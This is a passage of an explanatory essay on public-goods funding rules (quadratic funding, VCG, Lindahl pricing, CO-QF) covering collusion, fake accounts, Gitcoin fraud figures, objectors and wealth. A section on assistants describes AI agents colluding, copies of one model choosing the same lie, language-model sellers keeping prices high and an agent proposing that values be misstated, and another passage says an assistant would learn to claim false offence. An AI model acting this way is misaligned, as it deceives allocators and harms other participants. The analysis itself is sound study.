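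High values of k are realistic. Pasquini found values of about 12 to 120 in the main categories of two Gitcoin rounds in late 2020. A somewhat larger pool wouldn't have lowered k much. When sponsors increased the pool by 25% in the middle of one round, k dipped slightly and soon started rising again.

### Taxing the principals to fill the pool

Without a sponsor, the allocator could pay the full match and bill the principals for it. If they ignored the effect of their gifts on that bill, they would still give $25, $9 and $4, and the project would still get $100. Buterin and colleagues first assume this and then drop the assumption. People may well overlook a small change in a tax, but a personal assistant can easily calculate it.

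Suppose each of the three pays a third of the match and takes that into account when deciding what to give. Ana now gives 20.25 dollars, Ben 2.25 and Chloe nothing. The match is 13.50 dollars, so each owes 4.50 in tax, and the project gets 36 dollars. The group nets 84 dollars, more than the 75 from voluntary giving but well below the 99 from a simple majority vote with equal shares. Ben and Chloe are slightly worse off than when they free rode on Ana.

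In a large town where everybody benefits equally, funding would stop when another dollar would still add roughly two dollars of total benefit. If benefits grow with the square root of funding, the total raised would be about a quarter of the efficient level, though still far more than voluntary giving would raise.

The shortfall almost disappears when only a few people benefit. The 20 residents who want to restore the pond pay 2% of the tax that funds their match, so the tax hardly discourages them. Their $1,900 match costs each of the town's 1,000 residents $1.90. The pond gets nearly the right amount of money because the 980 residents who don't care about it pay for most of it.

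## Collusion and fake identities

Under VCG, Ana's pivotal tax depends on what the others report, so a friend can remove it by lying. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would split the 90 dollar cost of a footbridge equally, and it is worth 40 dollars each to Ana and Ben and nothing to Chloe. The town should reject it, because the benefits add up to only 80 dollars. But if Ana and Ben each overstate their value by 100 dollars, the reported benefits total 280 dollars and the allocator builds the bridge. Neither of them pays a tax, because the other's report is enough to justify building it. After paying their 30 dollar shares, Ana and Ben each gain 10 dollars and Chloe loses 30.

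Neither of them gains by backing out. If Ana went back to reporting 40, the town would still build the bridge and she would still net 10 dollars, but Ben would owe a tax of 20. So the pact needs no enforcement, and neither has to pay the other.

Ana and Ben risk misjudging Chloe. If the bridge would also cost her 100 dollars in lost business and she says so, their lies still lead to it being built, but they each owe 20 dollars in tax and end up 10 dollars worse off than without a bridge. A bigger lie makes the colluders surer of getting their way but exposes them to a bigger tax if they have guessed wrong. Green and Laffont (1979) describe this trade-off in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*. They also prove that no efficient rule that makes honesty best for each individual also makes it best for every group of two, or of ten, or of any other fixed size.

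Their other main result is more reassuring. If the colluders don't know what everyone else will report, the most they can expect to gain shrinks as the population grows. The gain per member becomes negligible for groups smaller than roughly the square root of the population, or about a hundred people in a town of 10,000.

When the project can be any size, colluders may have to pay one another. In the running example with equal cost shares, Ana and Ben maximize their combined gain if both report a = 4.67. Funding rises from $100 to $128, and together they gain $4.33. But Ben himself loses $2.50, so Ana has to compensate him. Chloe loses $6.22 and ends up worse off than with no project.

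People seem to form such pacts mainly when they can talk to each other. Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, had groups use this rule to choose between alternatives, some of which set one subgroup's interests against the other's. Everybody knew everybody's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude, but there was little collusion until members of a subgroup could talk to each other. Bierbrauer and Hellwig argue that a rule for public goods should withstand coalitions as well as individuals. *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves “Pivotal Mechanism” as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control* recommends the rule mainly for organisations whose members want very different things and are unlikely to collude.

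Coordination can also help. When Ana and Ben lied separately under Lindahl pricing, the project got only 36 dollars and an honest Chloe netted 12. If they coordinate, they claim a combined a of 7 instead of their true 8, the project gets 81 dollars and Chloe nets 18.

### One person with several accounts

A principal who can open a second account doesn't need an accomplice. Suppose the footbridge is worth 50 dollars to Ana and nothing to the others. With one account she can't profit, because the tax would exceed her gain. If she opens a second account, the cost is split into four shares of 22.50 dollars. If she then claims on each account that the bridge is worth 200 dollars, the town builds it and she owes no tax on either account. She pays 45 dollars for a bridge worth 50, and Ben and Chloe pay the other 45. A third account would only raise her share of the cost, so an attacker under VCG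 may want no more than one fake identity.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves that VCG and two other cost-sharing rules that encourage honest reporting also fail against fake identities when the group can exclude people from the good. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about some of the most important rules for sharing the cost of such goods.

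Quadratic funding rewards extra accounts far more. If Ana splits 100 dollars over 100 accounts and gives it all to her own project, the project gets 10,000 dollars, which it can pay to her without doing any work. Even if the allocator divides all matches by 20, she gets back 595 dollars.

A hundred real people could do the same and split the proceeds, but scaling down the matches would weaken their pact. With full matching, each member puts in one dollar and gets back 100, and a member who secretly withheld her dollar would end up 99 cents worse off. If matches are a tenth of the full amount, she gains 79 cents by withholding, so every member is tempted to do it. That temptation doesn't arise when one person controls all hundred accounts.

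### Projects that back each other

Donors can also collude by trading support. Pasquini considers two people who each run a project and have 100 dollars to give. With full matching, each can give all of it to their own project or split it evenly between the two.

| What the two do | Ana's profit | Ben's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their money for their own projects | 0 | 0 |
| Both give half to the other's project | 100 | 100 |
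| Only Ana gives half to the other's project | −50 | 191 |

In a single round, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each does best to keep the money. But Gitcoin's rounds recur every few months, so each can threaten to stop giving if the other doesn't reciprocate. Pasquini proves that this threat can keep the exchange going when nobody knows which round will be the last.

Larger rings can be profitable even if some members cheat. With 25 projects and full matching, a member who spreads her money evenly over all of them profits if she receives more than 20% of the money she expects in return. If the pool can pay only a twentieth of the full matches, she needs about 60%. Tight budgets therefore discourage such rings but don't rule them out.

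When a project's team members contributed to another project in two 2020 Gitcoin rounds, that project's team members reciprocated about 20% of the time. Pasquini considers this a minimum, because the platform's lists of team members may be incomplete. The figure doesn't measure how much of the giving was strategic, since developers who work on related software may admire each other's projects. Trading contributions should also be more attractive between projects in categories with separate pools, because they don't compete for the same money, but only one of the three main categories clearly showed that pattern.

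### Dividing a fixed pot

Fake identities do less damage if each account controls an equal share of a fixed pot. In the earlier example, six supporters of project A and four of project B split a $100 pot 60–40. If one supporter of B opens two more accounts, each side has six and the split becomes 50–50. Her influence triples, whereas under quadratic funding it would grow with the square of the number of accounts. The sponsor still never pays more than $100.

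An allocator might want to give poorer principals larger shares, but anyone can use fake accounts to look poor. Fake accounts also distort measures of inequality. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who own 10 dollars each. If one of them splits her money into accounts of 9 dollars and 1 dollar, measured inequality rises though nobody's wealth has changed. The paper proves that no measure can both ignore such splits and fall whenever a richer person gives money to a poorer one.

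Checking identities doesn't stop real voters from trading votes. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, studied the blockchain network Optimism, where selected voters divide a fixed pot among projects that have already proved useful. In its first round, a project's score was the sum of the square roots of the votes each person gave it. Suppose two voters have 100 votes each and different favourites. If each votes only for her own favourite, both projects gain 10. If they agree to split their votes equally between the two projects, both gain 14.1, which is 41% more, and the rules allow it.

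Optimism then tried averages and medians, which have a different weakness if the allocator ignores people who gave a project nothing. If ten voters each assign a project 100 tokens, five opponents can lower the average to 67 by each assigning it a tiny fraction of a token. Counting every voter, including those who gave zero, solves this for the average, but Yu and colleagues point out that the same fix can't be used for the median. If nine voters assign 10, 20 and so on up to 90 tokens, four near-zero votes lower the median from 50 to 30.

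### The scale of fraud in Gitcoin's GR14 round

Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, written after a quadratic funding round in 2022, reports that the platform flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donor accounts as fake or linked to an attack. These accounts made 27% of all contributions, worth about $879,000. Gitcoin removed their influence on the matching pool.

The flagged total overstates the fraud. Gitcoin estimated from a human-reviewed sample that 22.1% of accounts, or about 9,900, were fake. Even if the system caught all of them, it also flagged about 6,000 accounts that a human reviewer would have passed. Over four rounds, the system erred in both directions.

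| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Share of accounts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR11 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| GR12 | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| GR13 | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| GR14 | 22.1% | 35.8% |

Gitcoin partly blames the excess in GR14 on a budget cut that saved between $10,000 and $15,000. Human reviewers checked 3,000 accounts, down from 12,000 in the previous round, which left the detection model relying on crude rules of thumb.

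Many of the people behind the flagged accounts were "airdrop farming", which means making small donations in the hope that a project would later give its supporters free tokens. They weren't trying to steal from the matching pool, but Gitcoin notes that when some of them donated from many accounts at once, this distorted the matching just as much as a deliberate attack does. An allocator also can't estimate the amount of fraud from the size of its own pool, because the reward may come from somewhere else.

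### Identity scores and secret ballots

Gitcoin's first defence was to score donors by the accounts they chose to link, at GitHub, Google and several identity services. Each link increased a donor's influence on the match, from 50% of the standard amount up to 150%. If the allocator demands more links, fake identities become harder to build, but honest people must meet the same requirement, and some don't have a GitHub account or the time to collect credentials.

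The brief illustrates the choice between strict verification and detection with 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. Strict verification might give 20 accounts a full say and another 20 a partial one, and shut out the other 60. Detection lets everyone in and then removes suspects. If it removes 15 accounts, two of them wrongly, seven fakes remain among 85. Detection seems closer to the aim of giving weight to the many, but one participant in the discussion objected that its operators wouldn't know how many fakes remained. Detection also commits the operator to a permanent contest in which attacking takes fewer resources than defending.

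Even a perfect identity check would not stop bribery. *Rethinking FDD*, a later proposal about Gitcoin's fraud team, criticises the team's assumption that a round without fake accounts is optimal, since founders and donors can still trade favours. In Gitcoin's Grants Round 14, investigators found that influencers had been paid to announce that a project would probably reward its donors with tokens.

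Secret ballots discourage bribery because a briber who can't check how a donor voted has little reason to pay her. The donor must also be unable to prove her choice, or she could sell the proof. One way to prevent this is to let her secretly replace her vote later.

Secrecy does little to prevent collusion in a small group, because members can infer the votes from the result. In the earlier majority vote with equal shares, Ben's wish for 81 dollars of funding decides the outcome. Ana could pay him to ask for 144, which would gain her 9 dollars and cost him 3. She would know whether he had kept his word as soon as the allocator announced the total. Secrecy would not break up the footbridge pact either, because neither liar wants to leave it. Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. If only the allocator can see donations, nobody else can look for rings of fake accounts or confirm that the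 allocator applied the formula correctly.

### Smaller matches for donors who give together

Other defences leave the accounts alone and change the formula. Two people who give x and y dollars to the same project add 2√(xy) dollars to its quadratic match. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed multiplying each pair's contribution by

M / (M + T)

Here T is the sum of √(xy) over all projects both people support, and M is a number the allocator chooses. Two strangers whose only overlap is a small gift to the same project keep nearly the whole match, while two people who give large sums to the same projects lose most of it. No pair can draw more than 2M dollars. Without this limit, two colluders could take almost the entire pool by giving enough money to a project that pays them back.

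The limit applies to each pair, and a hundred accounts form 4,950 pairs. Pairwise limits therefore work well against a few large donors but poorly against many small fake ones. They also don't affect colluders who never give to the same project. One participant in the discussion imagined two conspirators who run separate publicity campaigns that persuade innocent strangers to fund worthless projects. Buterin agreed that this was a risk and doubted that any funding rule could remove it.

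CO-QF goes further by comparing groups instead of individuals. Miller and colleagues designed it after concluding that quadratic funding can give a project more than the efficient amount even without fraud. They prove that this happens if at least one donor cares about another person's benefit from the project. Such a donor gives partly on the other person's behalf, so the formula counts some of that person's benefit twice.

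In the running example, if Ana values Ben's benefit half as much as her own, she gives as though her a were 6.5. The project gets 132 dollars instead of 100, and the group loses 2.25 dollars of net benefit. If all three cared about each other as much as about themselves, they would raise funding to 900 dollars for a project worth 600 dollars at that level of funding. These calculations leave out the satisfaction people get from others' benefits, as Miller and colleagues do and as is common in economics.

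When the pool is limited, excess funding for one project comes out of the others. In one example, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another, but she has many friends who donate for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project takes the whole pool. A fake account is the extreme case of such a friend, since its donations serve only its owner.

To work out a project's match, CO-QF takes every pair of groups:

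1. It adds up what the project received from people who belong to the first group but not the second. Each gift counts in proportion to how strongly the donor belongs to the group.
2. It does the same for people in the second group but not the first.
3. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.

The match is the total over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If each donor is her own group, this is ordinary quadratic funding. If Ana and Ben form one group and Chloe another, their gifts of 25, 9 and 4 dollars draw a match of about 23 dollars instead of 62.

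The allocator still has to decide who belongs to which group. Gitcoin first looked at public records of event attendance and club membership, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping only donors who had supported exactly the same projects, but dropped the idea because fake accounts could look unrelated by each adding a few small gifts elsewhere. In the version it adopted, everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group, weighted by the share of their donations that went to it.

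This version completely stops the simplest attack. If Ana's 100 accounts give only to her own project, they all belong to one group and draw no match. But if each account gives half its dollar to her project and half to one of 50 others, with two accounts per project, her project draws a match of 1,225 dollars on gifts of 50. That is much less than 9,900 but still a large profit, at least before scaling. Miller and colleagues don't present CO-QF as a fraud defence, and Gitcoin uses other tools alongside it. Caps on each project's share also limit what one attacker can take. A 2026 round for security projects combined such caps with expert weights.

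### How well CO-QF has worked

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds. Six complained that ordinary quadratic funding rewarded popularity or marketing too much, and all eight thought CO-QF divided the money better. Half also worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part. Part of the appeal of ordinary quadratic funding was that a one-dollar gift might bring a project a hundred dollars, but under CO-QF a donor can't count on her gift adding anything to the match.

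Since CO-QF's introduction in late 2023, managers had used it, alone or blended with the old formula, in 32 of 38 rounds. Those 32 rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million distributed. This is reasonable evidence that managers prefer CO-QF, but weaker evidence that the money went to better projects. One of the researchers also worked part-time for Gitcoin during some of the work.

Their simulations test efficiency more directly, modelling 25 donors in five groups, with logarithmic benefits and varying amounts of concern for one another. CO-QF came closer to the greatest possible net benefit than either quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of concern tested, even when donors cared equally about everyone and the groups therefore gave no information about who cared about whom. But the model had only one project and no limit on the pool, and it included no donors who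 chose their groups strategically and no attackers who spread their donations to look diverse.

### Does the discount punish real communities?

One of the eight managers objected that CO-QF penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion. If several donors have watched the same projects deliver round after round, they will support the same ones, and the formula will treat them as connected.

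The table shows how much this can matter. It uses M = 5 for the pairwise limit and assumes that the donors support nothing else and don't change their gifts.

| Donors | Ordinary match | With pairwise limit | With CO-QF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 62 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 residents giving 5 dollars each to restore a pond | 1,900 | 950 | 0 |
| Two colluders giving 1,000 dollars each | 2,000 | 10 | 0 |
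| One person giving a dollar from each of 100 accounts | 9,900 | 8,250 | 0 |

The pairwise limit cuts the pond's match by half but the fake accounts' match by only a sixth, because the residents give more per person. Gitcoin's version of CO-QF treats all four groups alike. If the 20 residents also gave 5 dollars each to the local school, the pond would still get no match. If each resident instead gave 5 dollars to a different project, the pond would get 950 dollars, even though the pond itself hadn't changed.

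Buterin defended the discount when a participant in the discussion raised the case of donors who always support environmental projects. He argued that close-knit groups can already fund what they want through social pressure or local taxes, so they need less help than people who have nothing else in common. He added that a cause like the climate should do well under the rule because it attracts people from very different backgrounds.

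That argument is strongest for families, companies and towns with their own budgets. It is weaker for the residents around the pond, who may know each other well and still free ride. The theorem behind CO-QF concerns people who care about one another's benefit, but Gitcoin applies the formula using shared donations, which also group strangers who use the same software and don't care about one another. Ordinary quadratic funding handles those donors correctly. An allocator that knows people's departments or neighbourhoods could use those as groups instead, as Miller and colleagues suggest, though neighbours may not care about each other either. Blending CO-QF with ordinary quadratic funding, which Gitcoin allows, at least guarantees the pond some of its match.

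### When assistants can coordinate

Much of the protection against collusion comes from human limitations. Feri and colleagues' subjects rarely colluded until they could talk, but personal assistants can exchange messages almost effortlessly. Green and Laffont were reassured that colluders who can't communicate have to guess how many others are colluding. They need that number to choose the best lie, because in a large population each member of a group of n does best by reporting about n times the group's average value. Assistants could count the members of their group instead of guessing.

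If one company's assistants serve 3,000 of a town's 10,000 residents, they form a far larger bloc than the hundred or so that Green and Laffont's result covers. The assistants may not need to exchange messages to collude, because copies of one model that receive similar instructions may each choose the same lie, predicting that the others will do the same.

Assistants could also enforce pacts that people tend to break. The hundred donors who each gain 79 cents by withholding a dollar could no longer do so if their assistants ran code that the others could inspect. Inspection also undermines secret ballots, because an assistant that can show its records to a briber lets its principal prove how she voted.

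In simulated markets, language models setting prices for competing sellers have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. These agents see each other's prices every round, so they can punish a rival who undercuts them. VCG reports may stay private, which could make such punishment harder. The nearest example from a shared budget is the transcript described earlier, in which one agent suggested that both misstate their values and the other refused. These results make collusion between assistants plausible, but they don't show how often an allocator should expect it under the rules compared here.

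Shared models can cause problems even if every assistant is honest. Pasquini proves that, for given budgets, quadratic funding requires the largest matches when all donors divide their money in the same proportions. He mentions a Gitcoin feature from 2020 that let users copy another user's whole list of donations. An assistant that recommends the same five projects to a thousand people has the same effect. Under ordinary quadratic funding, those projects would receive enormous matches based on what may be a single judgement. Under CO-QF, they would get no match at all if nobody else gave to them, even if all thousand people had considered the advice and agreed with it.

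Green and Laffont's remedy for VCG, when the allocator knows which principals are coordinating, is to treat each coalition as a single participant. If Ana and Ben count as one in the footbridge example, they would pay a joint tax of 30 dollars to get the bridge built and gain only 20, so they have no reason to lie. An allocator could apply this to all the principals whose assistants come from the same developer. Their values would still count in full, and in the running example an honest Ana and Ben would together pay only about a dollar more in tax. But the developer's customers would have to divide the joint tax among themselves, and a thousand honest customers could end up paying tax because their assistants lied together.

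Any version of this remedy would be harsher under quadratic funding. If the allocator treated Ana, Ben and Chloe as one donor because they used the same assistant, their project would lose its entire match of 62 dollars.

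## Principals who object, and principals with less money

In the running example, everybody gains from the project. Suppose now that the project is an outdoor stage and that a fourth principal, Dev, lives next to it. Every dollar of funding brings him noise that he would pay 25 cents to avoid. Another dollar is worth spending only if it brings Ana, Ben and Chloe at least $1.25 of benefit, so the efficient level of funding, F, falls from $100 to $64, where 10/√F = 1.25. The group's net benefit at $64 is $80, after subtracting $16 of harm to Dev, compared with $75 at the old level.

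| Rule | Funding | Harm to Dev | Dev pays | Dev's net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic funding | 100 | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| Quadratic funding with negative contributions | 64 | 16 | 4 | −20 |
| VCG, no cost share for Dev | 64 | 16 | 4 | −20 |
| Lindahl pricing | 64 | 16 | −16 | 0 |

Under Lindahl pricing, Dev's price is minus 25 cents per dollar of funding. Ana, Ben and Chloe pay 80 dollars between them, of which 64 go to the stage and 16 to Dev. The 16 dollars exactly cover his harm because every dollar of funding harms him equally. If the first dollars did less harm than the last, he would make a profit, since the harm from the last dollar sets his price.

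VCG takes account of Dev's objection but doesn't compensate him. Without his report, the others would choose 100 dollars of funding and net 100. With it, funding falls to 64 dollars and they net 96, so he owes a pivotal tax of 4. He should still report honestly, since abstaining would leave him with 25 dollars of harm. The allocator could also pay him a lump sum, but its size must not depend on his report. For example, it might pay 20 dollars to everyone who lives within fifty metres of the stage, if it can estimate the noise independently.

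### Paying to oppose a project

Ordinary quadratic funding gives Dev no way to object. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting each donor choose whether the square root of her gift counts for or against the project. Dev's best choice is to spend 4 dollars against it, which subtracts 2 from the sum of the roots and reduces funding to (5 + 3 + 2 − 2)² = 64 dollars. The efficiency proof still holds, with opponents' marginal benefits counted as negative numbers.

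Opponents can already hurt a project by giving to all its rivals, but that is expensive. In *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, Buterin gives the example of a quadratic vote among five candidates. One vote against a candidate costs one token, but getting the same effect by voting once for each of the other four costs four. Under his version of negative votes, a project gets nothing if the square roots of the contributions against it add up to more than those for it, because squaring the negative sum would otherwise turn overwhelming opposition into funding.

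The same formula makes sabotage cheap. Dev's 4 dollars reduce the others' combined net benefit by 40 dollars, so somebody who doesn't mind the noise could threaten to give 4 dollars against the stage unless the others paid him off. Fake identities make sabotage cheaper still. A hundred accounts that each give one cent against the stage subtract 10 from the sum of the roots, which wipes out the project for a dollar, while a single honest opponent would have to spend 100 dollars. Supporters of rival projects would have a reason to try this, because Buterin would redistribute the lost matching money among those projects.

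Negative contributions can also backfire if the allocator gives smaller matches to donors who often support the same projects. Multiplying two negative roots gives a positive number, so a pair of opponents adds to the match. Suppose one supporter and two opponents each put in a dollar. The opponents have little in common with each other, so their pair counts almost in full and adds nearly 2 dollars. Both have often given to the same projects as the supporter, so each of those pairs counts at only a tenth and subtracts 20 cents. Their opposition raises the match from zero to about $1.60. To fix this, Buterin prefers to calculate separately what the supporters and the opponents would have drawn, take the square root of each amount, subtract one root from the other, and square the result.

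If the principals pay for the matching pool through a tax, everyone who doesn't care about a project has a slight reason to oppose it. Buterin and colleagues expect most people not to bother, but an assistant might. If the town's 1,000 residents share the cost of matching gifts to the pond, and benefits grow with the square root of funding, each of the 980 uninterested residents does best by paying about a twentieth of a cent to oppose the project. Together they spend about 50 cents, which cuts the pond's funding from about 1,900 dollars to about 500.

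In 2020, Gitcoin tried negative contributions, but only for media projects. The trial followed a dispute over whether a Twitter personality's large match had funded a public good or, as Buterin asked on HackerNoon, a public bad. Buterin reported in *reviewing the gitcoin grants round 5* (HackerNoon, 2020) that so few people used the option that it hardly affected the results. Some donors disliked it so much that they gave money to every project that had received a negative contribution. Many opponents said they would mind less if the platform hid negative contributions completely, though donors would then have less information during the round about how projects were doing. Buterin still thought that a funding system needs some way to filter out bad projects.

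Crowdfunding can give opponents a campaign of their own. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) sets one target for building a project and another for rejecting it. With refund bonuses, a supporter who is sure the project will succeed might pledge against it to collect the bonus, so the refunds must be designed so that nobody gains by backing the side she doesn't want. Programmes that reward projects after the fact have a more basic problem, because they can pay for good results but can't fine anyone for harm. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* lists this among its open questions.

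### Compensation or a veto

The noise from the stage is a good candidate for compensation because it has a physical cause, other people can measure it, and Dev can't easily escape it. But the payment should not rise if he chooses to expose himself to more of it. In an example from the Dallas Fed, a train is worth 100 dollars to a railroad, a field is worth 150 dollars to a farmer, and sparks from the train do 60 dollars of damage to each field. One train and one field give the best total, 190 dollars. If the railroad has to pay for all the damage, however, the farmer has a reason to plant a second field in the path of the sparks. Taxing the railroad and giving the money to somebody else avoids this, but leaves the farmer with the loss. For the stage, a lump sum could go to people who already lived nearby when the town proposed it. That would compensate Dev without paying others to move in.

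A veto protects Dev more strongly but could cost the others much more. The 64 dollars of funding gives them a net gain of 96 dollars before they pay him anything, so he could hold out for nearly all of that gain, about six times his harm. If everyone had a veto, large groups would rarely agree on anything, as with the footbridge. The case for a veto is strongest when a project would take something that already belongs to Dev, such as part of his garden, or put his life at risk. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) defends rights that their holders can trade away, in answer to Amartya Sen's argument that protecting individual rights can lead to outcomes everybody would prefer to avoid. If Dev would rather have 500 dollars than his flower bed, he could sell his veto for that amount.

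Some objections shouldn't count at all. Suppose a meeting hall is worth 50 dollars to each of 100 members of a despised minority, and each of the town's other 9,900 residents would pay a dollar to stop it. The objections add up to 9,900 dollars and the benefits to 5,000. The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case against utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by total wellbeing. R. M. Hare replied that real prejudices are never intense enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang points out that even mild prejudices can outweigh it if enough people share them, and would leave such preferences out of the sum. An allocator that follows Chang has to judge people's motives, which none of the funding rules requires.

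### When the objection is moral

A harder case is a plan to open the public library on Sundays. Dev lives too far away to hear anything, but he believes Sunday work is wrong, and it upsets him. He isn't prejudiced against anyone. Should his objection lower the library's funding?

Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that regulators should count such distress, measured by what people would pay to avoid it. American regulators have already done something similar when assessing a rule against prison rape, citing a survey in which people outside prison were willing to pay more than $300,000 to prevent one case. Posner and Sunstein would exclude commitments that conflict with the constitution or existing law, and they recognise that objections to other people's private conduct, or to Sunday trading, need some further limit. They would also ignore anyone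 who is willing to pay on principle but feels no loss. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, are more sceptical, arguing that what people would pay may be a poor measure of their wellbeing because they don't always want what is good for them.

Ignoring every moral preference wouldn't solve the problem, because the allocator would then have to ignore Ana's wish to end factory farming too. It could argue that animals suffer regardless of what Ana thinks, while Sunday opening harms only Dev, and only because he disapproves of it. That distinction seems reasonable, but Dev would reply that it assumes his religion is wrong.

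Compensating a principal who objects makes the problem worse because the allocator can't check how offended he is. Under Lindahl pricing, a fourth principal who doesn't mind the project at all does best by claiming that each dollar of funding causes him a dollar of distress. Funding then falls from $100 to $25, and he collects $25 for distress he doesn't feel. If each dollar really causes him 25 cents of distress, he does best by claiming $1.50, which reduces funding from $64 to $16 and leaves him $20 better off than with no project. An assistant that looks for the best deal would learn to claim offence even when its principal feels none.

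Sincere objectors may not want the money either. In the 1990s, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. In one survey, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when the question included an offer of money, and the amount made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The effect isn't universal. In a later randomized experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives could help overcome local opposition to such a site.

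It therefore seems best to let moral objections that the allocator decides to count lower a project's funding, but never to compensate the people who raise them. VCG and negative contributions both do this. Under VCG, someone who falsely claims 25 cents of distress per dollar pays 4 dollars and gains nothing. The drawback is that a sincere Dev must also pay 4 dollars for his objection to count, on top of the distress he still suffers.

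### The same harm costs less where people are poor

Dev's 25 cents is what he would pay to avoid the noise from each dollar of funding, which depends on his income. If he were poor, he might pay only 5 cents to avoid the same noise. The efficient level of funding would then rise from $64 to about $91. Under Lindahl pricing, he would receive about $4.50 instead of $16 and put up with more noise. Measuring harm this way usually makes poor neighbourhoods the cheapest place to put anything unpleasant, because people there can afford to pay less to avoid it.

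Equal influence is also harder to define when every available option harms somebody, as in choosing a site for a landfill. The core lets a group take its share of a pot and fund what it likes, but a group can't take its share of a landfill without the smell reaching other people. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* proposes two replacements for the core. It also finds that Lindahl equilibria, which are always fair when all projects are beneficial, can be very unfair in this setting.

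Benefits depend on wealth in the same way. The square root in quadratic funding reduces the effect of large gifts, but *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) notes that richer participants still have more power under quadratic voting. If Ana became richer and her *a* doubled, her influence would double, even if she enjoyed the project no more than before.

### Three ways to correct for wealth

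Suppose Ana is rich and Chloe is poor, and the allocator has 100 dollars to spend on a fountain or a water filter. Ana would pay 3 dollars for each dollar spent on the fountain. Chloe needs the filter badly but would pay only 1 dollar for each dollar spent on it, because a dollar matters four times as much to her as it does to Ana.

| What the allocator does | Fountain | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
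| Maximises total willingness to pay | 100 | 0 |
| Counts each of Chloe's dollars four times | 0 | 100 |
| Gives each an equal share of the pot | 50 | 50 |

The second row uses welfare weights, which multiply each person's figures by how much a dollar matters to her. They address the problem most directly, but someone has to choose them. The choice matters here because the whole pot moves from one project to the other as Chloe's weight passes 3. Weights also give people a reason to look poor. VCG can still make honest reporting each principal's best strategy if the allocator fixes the weights in advance and divides each principal's pivotal tax by her weight, but this doesn't stop anyone from hiding income.

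Equal shares avoid comparing how much a dollar matters to different people but, like the Nash rule, they ignore real differences in need. An allocator can compromise by giving unequal shares, since Kroer and Peters define Lindahl equilibrium for personal budgets of any size. If Chloe's budget were 80 dollars and Ana's 20, the filter would get 80. A small change in the budgets then causes only a small change in the result.

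If the town can choose only one project, it can't split a budget between them. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) instead gives each person the same amount of artificial money, which she can use only to buy chances of the outcomes she wants. In the paper's example, half of a town wants project A and half wants B. Each resident has one unit of money, and her favourite costs 2 while the other costs nothing, so everyone chooses a fifty-fifty lottery. Real wealth has no effect on the result. But because the artificial money has no other use, the allocator can't learn from it how many real dollars the projects deserve, and it can't compensate Dev.

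Equal budgets don't always determine which division is fair. Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of Ann and Bob, who are dividing a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann can argue that she should get the peanut butter cake, which is useless to Bob, and half of the chocolate one, while Bob can argue that each of them should get a whole cake. Both divisions, and others in between, are equitable under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, and every equitable division is a possible Lindahl equilibrium.

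### Should the allocator leave redistribution to others?

Many economists would rather fund projects according to willingness to pay and help poor people by giving them money. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe split the bill equally, and the allocator counts each of Chloe's dollars as four. The best level of funding falls from 100 dollars to 64, because Chloe would rather save money than have a larger project. She gains 4 dollars, Ben is unaffected and Ana loses 8. If the allocator kept funding at 100 and Ana gave Chloe 4 dollars, Chloe would be just as well off and Ana would lose only 4.

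Posner and Sunstein make a related argument about safety rules. Poor people spend less on safety because they need the money for other things, so a rule that makes them pay for more than they want may hurt them. But if a sponsor covers the cost, valuing Chloe's safety by her small budget gives her less protection without saving her any money. In practice, American regulators use a single figure for rich and poor alike, which was about $9 million per life when Posner and Sunstein wrote.

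The reply also assumes that somebody makes the transfer. Income taxes can discourage people from earning, but in the example a transfer would beat the weighted rule even if almost half of Ana's money were lost on the way. If nobody makes the transfer, it doesn't help Chloe that it would have been cheaper. An allocator that can bill its principals could make the transfer itself by setting cost shares according to income before anyone reports. If Chloe's share were about 29% and Ana's about 37%, Chloe would gain the same 4 dollars and the project would keep its 100. An allocator that only divides a pot can't do this.

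## What happened when the mechanisms were used with real money

Sponsors have run dozens of quadratic funding rounds since 2019. VCG and Lindahl pricing have had far less use for public goods, limited to a few small trials and some public budgets that follow related rules. Most of the evidence on quadratic funding comes from one community, the people who build and use Ethereum. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that programmes in that community, such as Gitcoin's rounds and Optimism's rewards for past work, have distributed more than $150 million. It lists measuring the results among the problems still unsolved.

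### Gitcoin's early rounds

Gitcoin distributed $38,000 in its first round in 2019. In the third round, that autumn, 477 donors gave $163,279 to 80 projects and the matching pool added $100,000. Buterin found in *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) that nearly half of the donated money came from four large gifts, but large gifts had little effect on the match. A donor's first dollar could bring a popular project more than $100 from the pool, while anything she gave beyond $100 added almost nothing to the match.

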